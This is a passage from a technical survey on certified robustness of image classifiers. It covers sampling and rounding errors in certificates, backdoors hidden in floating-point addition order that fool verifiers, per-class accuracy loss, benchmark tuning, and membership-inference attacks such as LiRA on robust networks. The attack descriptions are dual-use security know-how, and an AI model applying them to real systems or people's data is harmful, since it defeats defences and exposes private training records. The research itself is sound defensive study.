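These results were the best of their time, but the diffusion denoisers described in the previous section have since reached 52.4% on ImageNet at the same radius. SmoothAdv is also slow to train because eight noisy copies and ten attack steps require 80 forward and backward passes per image before the training step itself. Later methods such as consistency training avoid the attack.

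### The best empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy. The network has 94 layers and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. For comparison, the small ResNet-18 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reached 50.5% with fast adversarial training.

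Larger networks and more data will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the scaling trends they measured that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that getting far beyond their result by scaling alone is impractical.

The second entry on the leaderboard shows why an attack result is less reliable than a proof. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation, added to a trained network, that suppresses small variations of its features around their average. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 75.28%. But the operation disturbs the gradients that most attacks follow. When testers used a smoother substitute for it to compute the gradients, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network.

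The best deterministic certified accuracy at 8/255 in De Palma's comparison is SortNet's 40.4%, 33 points below the best AutoAttack accuracy. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 reached only 41.6% under AutoAttack, so most of the gap comes from the larger networks and additional data that have helped adversarial training, rather than from the lack of a proof. Certified training has gained less from them so far at this radius, although De Palma notes that generated images can improve SortNet too.

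Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracy of 82% to 94% for robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, against 99.4% for its ordinary reference network. The loss is still substantial when both networks have the same architecture.

### When a proof is worth its cost

De Palma's teachers and students allow a rough calculation. Suppose that an attacker alters a share a of the inputs and always succeeds where an adversarial example exists. The classifier's accuracy is then

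(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × true robust accuracy.

The student's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy. The teacher's true robust accuracy is unknown, but lies between its certified accuracy and its AutoAttack accuracy. If it is below the value given in the table, the student is the better choice.

| Share of inputs attacked | 2/255 (teacher's AutoAttack accuracy: 73.3%) | 8/255 (teacher's AutoAttack accuracy: 41.6%) |
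|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 57.9% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 37.9% | never |
| 5% | never | never |

If fewer than about 9% of inputs are attacked at 2/255, or fewer than about 39% at 8/255, the teacher is more accurate overall even if every attack on it succeeds. If all inputs are attacked, the student is more accurate once a new attack lowers the teacher's robust accuracy by nine points at 2/255 or six points at 8/255.

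Drops of that size have been common for new kinds of defence but not for plain adversarial training, which withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues in 2018. For average accuracy, an adversarially trained network is therefore usually the better choice, especially at 8/255.

The calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as in a system that controls access or steers a vehicle, a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack can justify losing several points of clean accuracy. A certificate also applies to an individual input, so a user can accept certified predictions automatically and send the others to a person. This requires a fast verifier, and De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound takes too long to check each input in real time.

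On simple tasks, certified training loses very little clean accuracy compared with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues trained an MNIST student at ε = 0.3 with 98.9% clean accuracy, 0.6 points below its adversarially trained teacher. The student's certified accuracy was 94.0%, slightly above the teacher's 93.8% accuracy when tested with AutoAttack.

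## Checking that a certificate is sound and what it leaves open

The proofs in the earlier sections are correct, but a program that implements one can still issue a false certificate, and people can misread a valid one. An auditor should check the sampling and the arithmetic first, because an error in either can invalidate the radii. The later checks cover what valid radii mean, which classes lose accuracy, and whether a comparison with other methods is fair.

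### Sampling errors

Randomized smoothing with a failure probability of α = 0.001 per certificate may produce an average of up to ten false certificates in every 10,000, and nobody can tell which ones are false.

This hardly affects certified accuracy. If the program draws fresh noise for each image, the chance of more than 21 false certificates is below 0.1%. A tester who finds 6,000 certified and correct predictions among 10,000 images can therefore claim, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 5,979 of them are valid. Liang also separates estimated certified accuracy from true certified accuracy and suggests a one-sided confidence limit for the true value.

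A user who relies on every certificate being correct needs a stricter limit. Dividing α by the number of certificates, 10,000 here, gives 0.0000001 and keeps the chance that any of them is false below 0.1%. This reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.15 to 1.13 for a candidate with 99,000 votes, and from 1.91 to 1.80 for a unanimous vote.

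Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false certificate. If an attacker can submit the same unstable input 1,000 times, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A builder can cause the same problem by accident by certifying an image at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius without dividing α among the levels.

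Auditors should also check that the program uses separate samples to choose the leading class and to estimate its vote share. Suppose two classes each get exactly half of the noisy votes, so the votes justify no positive radius. With separate samples, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If the program uses one sample for both steps, either class can lead by luck, and the chance doubles.

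Abstentions have to count as failures. If a classifier certifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly, gets 100 wrong and abstains on 300, its certified accuracy is 60%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise it to 86%.

Average radii can mislead in the same way. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) found that the average radius for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.80 at σ = 0.5 to 1.80 at σ = 3. When they counted misclassified images as having radius zero, the average fell from 0.51 to 0.32, because the noisier classifier misclassified most images.

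### Rounding errors in the certificate

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision (about 16 decimal digits in the 64-bit format). Rounding can make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one, and adversarial examples may exist in the thin shell between the two.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched just inside the computed radius for perturbations that change the prediction. For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, the exact l2 radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Their attack moves the input by the computed radius along the shortest path to the boundary. It then tries thousands of nearby perturbations, shifting each value by at most two floating-point steps, until one changes the prediction while its measured length is still within the radius. An image of a handwritten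 1, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925. A perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changed the prediction to 0.

| Source of the certificate | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| exact formula | random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | up to about 50% |
| exact formula | linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.2% |
| β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds | MNIST network with one hidden neuron | 2.6% |
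| mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU's on or off state as a variable | MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons | 15.8% |

If the certificates were valid, every figure in the last column would be zero. The limit is about 50% because rounding makes the radius too large about as often as too small.

Some of these attacks succeed because of rounding in the perturbation's length, not in the radius. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on linear classifiers, counting a success only if a proven upper limit on the perturbation's length was within the radius. The success rate fell to about 5% for random classifiers and to at most 0.16% for the MNIST ones. They did not apply this stricter rule to the neural networks.

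The tests on neural networks also used the least favourable radius for each image. Jin and colleagues moved the image in steps of 0.00001 until they found an adversarial example, then tested whether the verifier would certify exactly that distance. At a fixed radius such as 2/255, a rounding error of this size matters only for images whose true radius is almost exactly 2/255. Small rounding errors are therefore unlikely to change published certified accuracies much, although they can invalidate individual certificates.

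Subtracting a small safety margin from each radius does not restore the proof, because the error depends on the model and the data. In a linear classifier constructed with a constant and input values of 3.3 billion, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues also report that an attacker can defeat some linear classifiers even after the user subtracts 0.1 from the radius.

The repair by Jin and colleagues, rounded interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, the program rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true result always lies between them. For example, it stores 1/3 as the nearest floating-point numbers below and above it. The program calculates the whole radius this way and reports the lower limit. Jin and colleagues prove that the reported radius is valid if the original formula is valid in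 exact arithmetic. On random linear classifiers, the repair reduced the attack's success rate to zero under both rules. Jin and colleagues left its use in neural-network verifiers to later work.

They also attacked randomized smoothing, but those results do not isolate the effect of rounding. At σ = 7 and α = 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 21.1% of certified images when the smoothed classifier voted over 100 noisy copies, and on 4.8% with 10,000 copies. Each attack tried up to 1,000 nearby inputs, so chance alone could flip a close vote on one of them. The sharp drop with more copies suggests that sampling error caused many of the successes.

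### Rounding in the deployed network

A correctly rounded certificate can still fail in use, because running the network also introduces rounding errors. The verifier's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the results of the program the user runs depend on the hardware and software.

One reason floating-point results vary is the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is therefore 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many units, and the order can depend on the software library and the number of images processed together, or even change from one run to the next.

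Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors. They took an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained for an l-infinity radius of 0.1 and added a neuron whose output depends on the precision or the order of addition. That output either leaves the network's accuracy at its normal 98.11% or reduces it to 0.11%. One version of the modified network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had the normal accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and the reduced accuracy when it processed them singly.

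Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on the networks, including DeepPoly and several versions of β-CROWN. A verifier that allowed for every possible order and precision of the arithmetic would have certified none of the images.

| What triggers the backdoor | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| a different precision from the verifier's | 10 of 10 |
| order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
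| order of addition, harder to detect | 6 of 10 |
| order of addition, hardest to detect | 10 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor needs a rare order of addition, and none of the eight tested combinations of hardware, library and batch size triggered it. Each of the other backdoors worked in at least one tested environment.

These attacks require someone who can alter the network and knows where it will run. They are a serious concern for a company that buys a model together with its certificates, but much less so for a team that trains its own. Measuring clean accuracy on the final hardware, at the batch size used there, would expose backdoors as crude as these, but could miss one that affects only a few images.

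Szász and colleagues do not offer a repair, but they prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and known, and if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. They also suspect that finding the worst order for a sum is NP-hard in general.

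Software that fixes the order to make results exactly reproducible slows a system down and takes considerable engineering work, according to *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations up to a set tolerance. Another option is to verify the program code instead of the ideal network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers have given mixed results on such code and do not scale well to large networks, whereas the best verifiers for ideal networks can handle more than a million neurons. For Lipschitz networks, Murray has developed certification that accounts for floating-point execution.

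### Certified predictions on attacked inputs

Researchers can compare certified predictions with the true labels of their test images. Once a classifier is deployed, nobody knows the true label, and an attacker may have altered the input before the classifier receives it, so a prediction with a valid certificate may still be wrong.

The panda image from the section on smoothing had a certified radius of 0.47 at σ = 0.5. If an attacker moves it by an l2 distance of 1.5, to a point where the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "gibbon", the smoothed classifier predicts "gibbon" with a valid radius of 0.64, larger than that of the original image. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but point out that there is no theoretical guarantee of this.

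They also describe a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, its certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.5 × 0.674 = 0.34

at every input. On CIFAR-10, where each class has a tenth of the test images, all the images would have a certificate, but certified accuracy would be 10%. The auditor's check is therefore to compare the certified predictions with true labels, since the share of inputs that receive a certificate can be high for a useless classifier.

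Cullen and colleagues also argue that publishing radii can help attackers. With a published radius, an attacker knows that searching inside the ball is pointless and can start just outside it. The researchers therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy has limited value, however, because an attacker who has a copy of the model and knows the noise level can compute the radii. Knowing the radius also doesn't make an attack inside the ball possible.

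Defenders of certification can reply that the guarantee holds as defined. If an input is clean and its radius exceeds ε, no attacker limited to changes of size ε can alter the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this.

The guarantee is also useful when the input may already have been attacked. Suppose the user receives x′, which lies within ε of an unknown clean input x. If the certified radius at x′ is larger than ε, x lies inside the certified ball around x′, so both inputs get the same prediction. A user who accepts only such inputs therefore knows that the attack has not changed any accepted prediction. The clean input may still have been misclassified, or the ball may be so large that it contains images of another class.

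All of this depends on the attacker staying within ε. A user who sets ε = 0.5 would accept the false "gibbon" because its radius of 0.64 exceeds ε, but the attacker moved the panda three times as far as that limit allows.

The remaining disagreement is about how people will use certificates. Some argue that partial protection is better than none, but Cullen and colleagues respond that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other security measures, turning certification into "security theater". They draw an analogy with differential privacy, where formal promises can become advertising material. Their concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction about users' behaviour rather than a measured effect.

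### Uneven accuracy across classes

Average accuracy can hide a class that the defended classifier rarely gets right. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy copies of the images, smoothed the classifiers with the same σ, and measured accuracy for each class.

| σ | Class with the lowest accuracy | Class with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
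| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

As σ rose from 0.12 to 1, the highest per-class accuracy fell by 21 percentage points and the lowest by 47. At σ = 1, the classifier recognised 68% of the ships but only 22% of the cats.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the region the base classifier assigns to each class. If other classes surround a region, strong noise moves most copies of an input out of it, and the class loses the vote. In the earlier single-number example, where the base classifier returned B only between −0.613 and 0.613, the smoothed classifier still returns B between about −0.60 and 0.60 at σ = 0.5. Above σ = 0.91, B loses the vote even at the centre, so the smoothed classifier never returns it.

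Training on noisy copies reduces the problem but does not always solve it. Without such training, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier scored 0% on more than three quarters of the classes at σ = 0.5 and 98% on one, which suggests that it gave almost every image the same label. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that even with noisy training, the accuracy gap between two classes can approach 100 points on a constructed dataset. When the dataset's values lie between 0 and 1, the effect begins at a σ of about 0.7, which is within the range that researchers use.

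Smoothing causes only part of the gap in accuracy between classes. Without any noise, the same CIFAR-10 classifier already ranged from 78% accuracy on its hardest class to 96% on its easiest. An auditor should therefore compare each class's accuracy before and after adding the defence.

The test also has to include enough images of each class. Cohen and colleagues based their ImageNet results on 500 photographs, too few to show which of the dataset's 1,000 classes lost their protection.

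### Fair comparison of methods

Certified training methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so each method can produce many networks, but researchers usually publish only one. Of the two distillation methods in the previous section, AD-CERT had the higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and CC-Dist the higher clean accuracy, so which one ranks higher depends on the measure used.

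A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network improves on its clean or certified accuracy without doing worse on the other. These networks form a Pareto front, which shows the best certified accuracy available at each level of clean accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues for comparing whole fronts. It reports that some earlier studies tuned for certified accuracy alone and others for the sum of both accuracies, while most did not disclose their goal.

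They then applied the 300-trial search from the previous section to IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. The search chose the learning rate, the training radius, the length of each training phase and the mixing weights, using earlier results to pick each new combination. To save time, it estimated certified accuracy with fast bounds. A complete verifier then tested a selection of the best networks.

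In nearly every comparison, the search found networks that beat the published ones on both measures. The gain was largest on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP improved by about two percentage points on each. Poor settings had hurt the older methods' results. Later studies had dropped the gradual shift from the loss on unperturbed images to the worst-case loss, and restoring it was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

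| Benchmark | Methods on the combined Pareto front |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | SABR, MTL-IBP |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP |
| TinyImageNet at 1/255 | SABR, MTL-IBP |

The newer methods therefore have a clear advantage only at small radii, since equal tuning removes much of their reported lead at 8/255.

The new fronts are not fully reliable either, because the main search chose its settings on the test images, as earlier studies had done. On 10,000 images, a certified accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about half a point. If 300 equally good networks had independent errors of this size, the best would look about 1.4 points too good by luck. The true effect is probably smaller, because networks tested on the same images make many of the same mistakes. But some reported gains are only one or two points. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 search with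 separate validation images, every front was worse.

Different types of certification method are even harder to compare. Cullen and colleagues point out that the yearly verification competition leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods, and that papers rarely compare methods on time, memory or how well they can run in parallel. They add that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart the inputs in a dataset usually are.

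### What to report with a certified accuracy

A credible claim about a certified classifier should include:

- the norm and the radius, with evidence that people still see the original class throughout the ball
- the attacks that the ball leaves out, such as rotations, patches or changes measured in another norm
- clean accuracy, accuracy under a named attack, and certified accuracy, all on the same test images, with errors, abstentions and timeouts counted as failures
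- the number of test images and how the researchers selected them
- whether the guarantee is deterministic or probabilistic and, if it is probabilistic, the noise level, the number of samples, the value of α, and whether α covers one certificate or the whole set
- confirmation that the program used separate samples to choose the class and to estimate its vote share
- the verifier and its time limit per input
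- how the certificate accounts for rounding, and the precision, hardware, software library and batch size of both the verifier and the deployed model
- the clean and certified accuracy of the worst class
- the number of settings tried, the images used to choose among them, and results at several points of the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy
- training time, and the time and memory needed for one certificate
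- who can see the radii, and what the system does with an input that has no certificate or too small a radius

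## Testing whether a certified model reveals its training data

A certificate doesn't show whether an outsider can work out which records went into a classifier's training set. A limited search found direct membership-inference tests on certified networks only in work by Song and colleagues, who reported a large leak on one dataset and none on another.

### Why stability may expose the training records

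Training enforces stability only around the training examples, so predictions may not be stable around new inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD correctly classified 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images.

The simplest membership attack guesses "member" whenever the classifier gets an image right. If half of the images are members, then

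attack accuracy = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

This network classified 100% of clean training images and 87% of clean test images correctly, so the attack would be right 56% of the time. If the attacker first perturbs each image with PGD, the accuracy gap widens to 49 points and the attack is right 75% of the time.

Song and colleagues compare the perturbation ball to a set of "virtual training points" that the network has to fit around each record. To test whether fitting these points increases the record's influence, they removed ten CIFAR-10 images from the training set, one from each class, retrained the network and measured how much its confidence on the removed images changed. They did this six times, for a total of 60 images. The robust network's confidence changed more than a naturally trained network's did.

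### Three tests of membership

In each of their main tests, the attacker has an image and its true label, and guesses "member" if the network's confidence in that label is above a threshold. The tests differ in where they measure the confidence:

- on the clean image
- on the image after a PGD attack within the ball used in training
- at the verified worst case, a proven lower limit on the confidence throughout the ball

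The third test applies only to certified networks, and the attacker needs the network's weights to compute the bound. The attacker does not need to know the exact ε used in training. The PGD test worked best with ε set to 9/255 or 10/255 against face classifiers trained with adversarial methods at 8/255.

Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest attack accuracy on the records they were testing. A real attacker would have to estimate it from shadow models, which imitate the target and are trained on similar data. Choosing the best threshold afterwards also slightly raises the measured accuracy by chance. With the numbers of photographs in the face dataset below, accuracy would average about 51.6% against a model that leaks nothing.

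### Results on three datasets

The Yale Face experiment used 2,414 greyscale photographs of 38 people under different lighting, 1,900 of them for training. The l-infinity radius was 8/255. The certified methods were IBP, Wong and Kolter's bound, and a related method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev that also passes ranges of values through the network.

| Training on Yale Face | Clean test accuracy | Certified, training images | Certified, test images | Attack on clean image | Attack with PGD | Attack with verified worst case |
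|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98.25% | – | – | 55.85% | 54.27% | – |
| Wong and Kolter | 92.80% | 96.37% | 68.87% | 55.90% | 60.40% | 64.48% |
| Mirman and others | 83.27% | 43.32% | 18.09% | 65.11% | 65.64% | 67.05% |
| IBP | 85.80% | 89.58% | 36.77% | 60.45% | 66.28% | 76.05% |

IBP training raised the best attack accuracy from 55.85% to 76.05%. Membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which attack accuracy exceeds 50%, rose from 11.7% to 52.1%, a factor of about 4.5. With only 514 test photographs, each attack accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain the increase.

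The certificates alone account for almost all of this leak. The IBP network gave a correct, certified prediction for 89.58% of its training photographs and 36.77% of the others. An attacker who guesses "member" for exactly those photographs is right 76.4% of the time, slightly more often than with the best threshold on the verified confidence. A service that tells users whether their input has a certificate could therefore reveal membership even if it hides its confidence scores. This result adds a reason not to publish radii, which Cullen and colleagues already advised against because radii might help someone change a prediction.

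The outcome was different on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, at a radius of 0.1.

| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Certified, training images | Certified, test images | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100% | 92.18% | – | – | 57.12% |
| Wong and Kolter | 75.13% | 74.29% | 61.77% | 61.45% | 50.58% |
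| Mirman and others | 86.44% | 85.47% | 69.69% | 68.89% | 50.79% |
| IBP | 89.85% | 86.26% | 79.20% | 74.17% | 52.67% |

All three certified networks leaked less than the natural one. Song and colleagues explain that these networks fitted their training data poorly, so they behaved almost the same on training and test images. Certified training needs a large network to fit the data, because a loose bound makes the network learn to be stable under changes beyond the ball. But enlarging the network can loosen the bound further. When Song and colleagues widened the IBP network for Yale Face, its certified training accuracy and its leakage both rose at first and then both fell.

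They tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by shrinking the training set to 10,000 images, a fifth of the usual number, so that a small network could fit it. They trained the network with Wong and Kolter's method at several radii. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the simple attack to certified accuracy, or to clean accuracy for the natural network.

| l-infinity radius | Certified, training images | Certified, test images | Best attack accuracy | Simple attack |
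|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural training | – | – | 71.50% | 64.0% |
| 0.25/255 | 99.99% | 68.18% | 76.18% | 65.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 99.97% | 60.89% | 77.36% | 69.5% |
| 0.75/255 | 99.85% | 54.71% | 78.50% | 72.6% |
| 1/255 | 98.61% | 50.74% | 77.16% | 73.9% |
| 1.25/255 | 95.36% | 46.70% | 75.41% | 74.3% |
| 1.5/255 | 90.19% | 44.23% | 72.69% | 73.0% |

The best attack accuracy rose to 78.50% at a radius of 0.75/255, then fell as the network became less able to fit the data. At the largest radius, it was only about one percentage point higher than with natural training. Most of the natural network's leakage came from the small training set, since the attack was only 57.43% accurate against a natural network trained on all 50,000 images. The radii are far below the 2/255 and 8/255 that researchers now use for CIFAR-10. None of the three certified methods could scale to the large network that Song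 and colleagues used for the full dataset.

Their general claim that all six robust training methods make a network more vulnerable than natural training does goes further than these results support. Each method increased vulnerability on at least one dataset, but none of the certified ones did on Fashion-MNIST. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, repeats the claim without mentioning this exception. A more accurate summary is that certified training increased leakage when the network fitted its training data closely and reduced it when the network could not fit it closely.

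### Adversarial training and PixelDP

On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 raised the accuracy of the best membership inference attack from 57.43% to 75.67%. The accuracy was lower at smaller radii, 66.54% at 2/255 and 72.43% at 4/255. An attack that pushed each image towards all nine wrong classes was right for 91% of the cats but 69% of the cars. Song and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 55.36% to 60.13%, for a network that recognises people's activities from smartphone sensors.

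In the same paper, adversarial training with PGD gave a best attack accuracy of 68.83% on Yale Face, between the results for Wong and Kolter's method and IBP. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave 64.49%, far above all three certified methods. Certified models therefore do not consistently leak more than adversarially trained ones. How closely the network fits its training records seems to matter more.

An appendix to the paper contains the only test on a noise-based certified defence. Song and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that PixelDP's developers had trained for an l2 radius of 0.1. PixelDP is a forerunner of randomized smoothing. Using only the classifier's confidence on clean images, the attack was right 64.43% of the time, against 55.85% for a natural classifier. The 55.85% is identical to the natural result on Yale Face, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The natural CIFAR-10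 network in the main experiments gave 57.43%, and the increase over that baseline is still seven points.

### Stronger attacks on individual records

An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack determines with certainty whether 0.1% of the records were in the training data and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is 50.05%, almost the same as guessing for every record. Researchers therefore now measure the true-positive rate (the share of training-set members found) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members).

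Attacks that apply a threshold to the network's confidence do badly on this measure. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested such an attack on a CIFAR-100 network. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 75.6%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found only 0.08% of the members, fewer than random guessing would. A network is often confident about an image because the image is easy, whether or not the network trained on it. The records most at risk are unusual ones, which a network classifies correctly only if they were in its training set.

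The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, corrects for the difficulty of each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. For each model, the attacker converts the confidence p in the true label to ln(p/(1 − p)), and then fits one bell curve to the values from models that included the record and another to the rest. The attack score is

Λ = (height of the "in" curve at the target's value) / (height of the "out" curve at the target's value).

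Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 4 for "in" and 1 for "out". If the target's value is 3.5, which corresponds to a confidence of 97%, the score is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence that the image is a member. For an easy image with means of 4.1 and 4.0, the same confidence would provide almost no evidence about membership. On the CIFAR-100 network, LiRA found 25.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) treats LiRA as the strongest known membership attack.

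Li and colleagues then used LiRA to compare natural training with four kinds of adversarial training, with perturbations of up to 8/255. TRADES penalises the difference between the predictions on clean and attacked images. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, which makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference between training and test accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

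| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy gap | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, accuracy gap | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7.2 | 8.2% | 29.7 | 34.2% |
| PGD with AWP | 10.6 | 10.6% | 30.9 | 39.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 11.4 | 12.4% | 44.6 | 57.5% |
| TRADES | 16.2 | 17.9% | 49.0 | 60.2% |
| PGD | 17.0 | 23.8% | 48.2 | 68.6% |

The stronger attack confirms that adversarial training leaks more than natural training. On CIFAR-10, PGD training almost tripled the share of members found.

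The share of an attacker's accusations that are correct depends on both these rates and the share of members among the people tested. If only 1% are members, the 23.8% true-positive rate yields about 24 correct accusations and 10 false ones for every 10,000 people, so 71% of the accusations are correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 99.6% would be correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that this share drops substantially for models that generalise well when the attacker has to set the threshold from shadow models and members are rare. The small group of records that LiRA flags most confidently also changes from run to run. The paper therefore recommends using LiRA's scores to rank records by risk.

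An attacker who sees only the predicted class can still estimate how far an image lies from the decision boundary by altering the image until the class changes. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) studies leakage in this setting and uses randomized smoothing to calculate certified radii. This matters for certified defences because their training tries to move the boundary away from the training records. On Yale Face, 94.4% of the IBP network's training photographs kept the correct class under PGD, compared with 69.7% of its test photographs. An attacker who guessed membership from this check alone would be right 62% of the time. However, PGD requires the network's gradients, and an attacker who sees only classes would have to make many queries to find similar perturbations.

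If a smoothed classifier reports a radius from the short formula of Cohen and colleagues along with its prediction, anyone who knows σ can convert that radius into a lower bound on the vote share, which is a form of confidence score.

The same limited search found no LiRA or label-only test on any certified model. It also found no membership-inference test of any kind on a modern smoothed classifier, a Lipschitz network or a network trained with a mixed loss such as SABR or CC-IBP. The closest evidence for smoothing comes from Li and colleagues, who added Gaussian noise to the training images. Their attack identified 8.3% of the members, compared with 8.2% without noise. But the noise was probably much weaker than smoothing requires, because it lowered test accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points. They also attacked the network's ordinary predictions rather than a vote over noisy copies.

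There is only indirect evidence that Lipschitz networks may reveal their training data. The larger LipNeXt shows robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, and membership attacks exploit this kind of gap between training and test performance.

### Reducing the leak

Temperature scaling is a simple countermeasure that makes all of the model's predictions less confident by dividing the class scores by a number above 1 before converting them to probabilities. Song and colleagues found that it lowered the attack accuracy against adversarially trained networks without changing any predicted class. Because the predicted classes stay the same, temperature scaling cannot stop an attack that uses only those classes. It also does not change which images have a certificate.

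Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, show that a defence against membership inference can easily look better than it is. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to confuse attackers, and its developers had reported an attack accuracy of 50.3% on one dataset. An attack using simple thresholds, set separately for each class, raised this to 74.2%. Another defence, training the model against a simulated membership attacker, did no better than stopping ordinary training early. Song and Mittal therefore recommend testing each defence against an attacker who knows about it, and comparing it with early stopping.

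A second approach is to improve the network's stability on new images. Song and colleagues tried a penalty that another team had developed for adversarial training. The penalty grows with the differences between clean and attacked images in the average and covariance of their class scores. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) instead penalises the variance of the loss across each batch of training examples, because networks tend to memorise examples with a high loss.

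| Countermeasure | Training and dataset | Measure of leakage | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching class scores | PGD, Yale Face | attack accuracy | 68.8% → 63.1% | 96.7% → 94.8% | 77.6% → 88.5% |
| Matching class scores | PGD, Fashion-MNIST | attack accuracy | 64.5% → 51.5% | 90.9% → 87.0% | 68.1% → 78.7% |
| DeMem | PGD, CIFAR-10 | members found at 0.1% false positives | 20.3% → 12.4% | 81.3% → 80.1% | 36.0% → 35.0% |
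| DeMem | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | members found at 0.1% false positives | 12.1% → 8.5% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 44.4% → 42.9% |
| DeMem | PGD, CIFAR-100 | members found at 0.1% false positives | 67.2% → 64.7% | 50.9% → 50.5% | 15.8% → 15.6% |

Matching the class scores lowered leakage and raised robust accuracy, but it reduced clean accuracy by two to four points. On Yale Face, the membership advantage was still more than twice that of natural training. DeMem reduced clean accuracy by less, but it helped little on CIFAR-100 with PGD. It is also unclear why DeMem works, since one way to reduce the variance is to fit the hardest examples more closely, which the method is meant to prevent.

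AWP may be the most promising option. In experiments by Li and colleagues, adding it to PGD training cut the share of CIFAR-10 members found from 23.8% to 10.6%, while clean test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 82.6%. The result varied considerably between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. None of these studies applied its countermeasure to a certified network.

### Whether the conflict is fundamental

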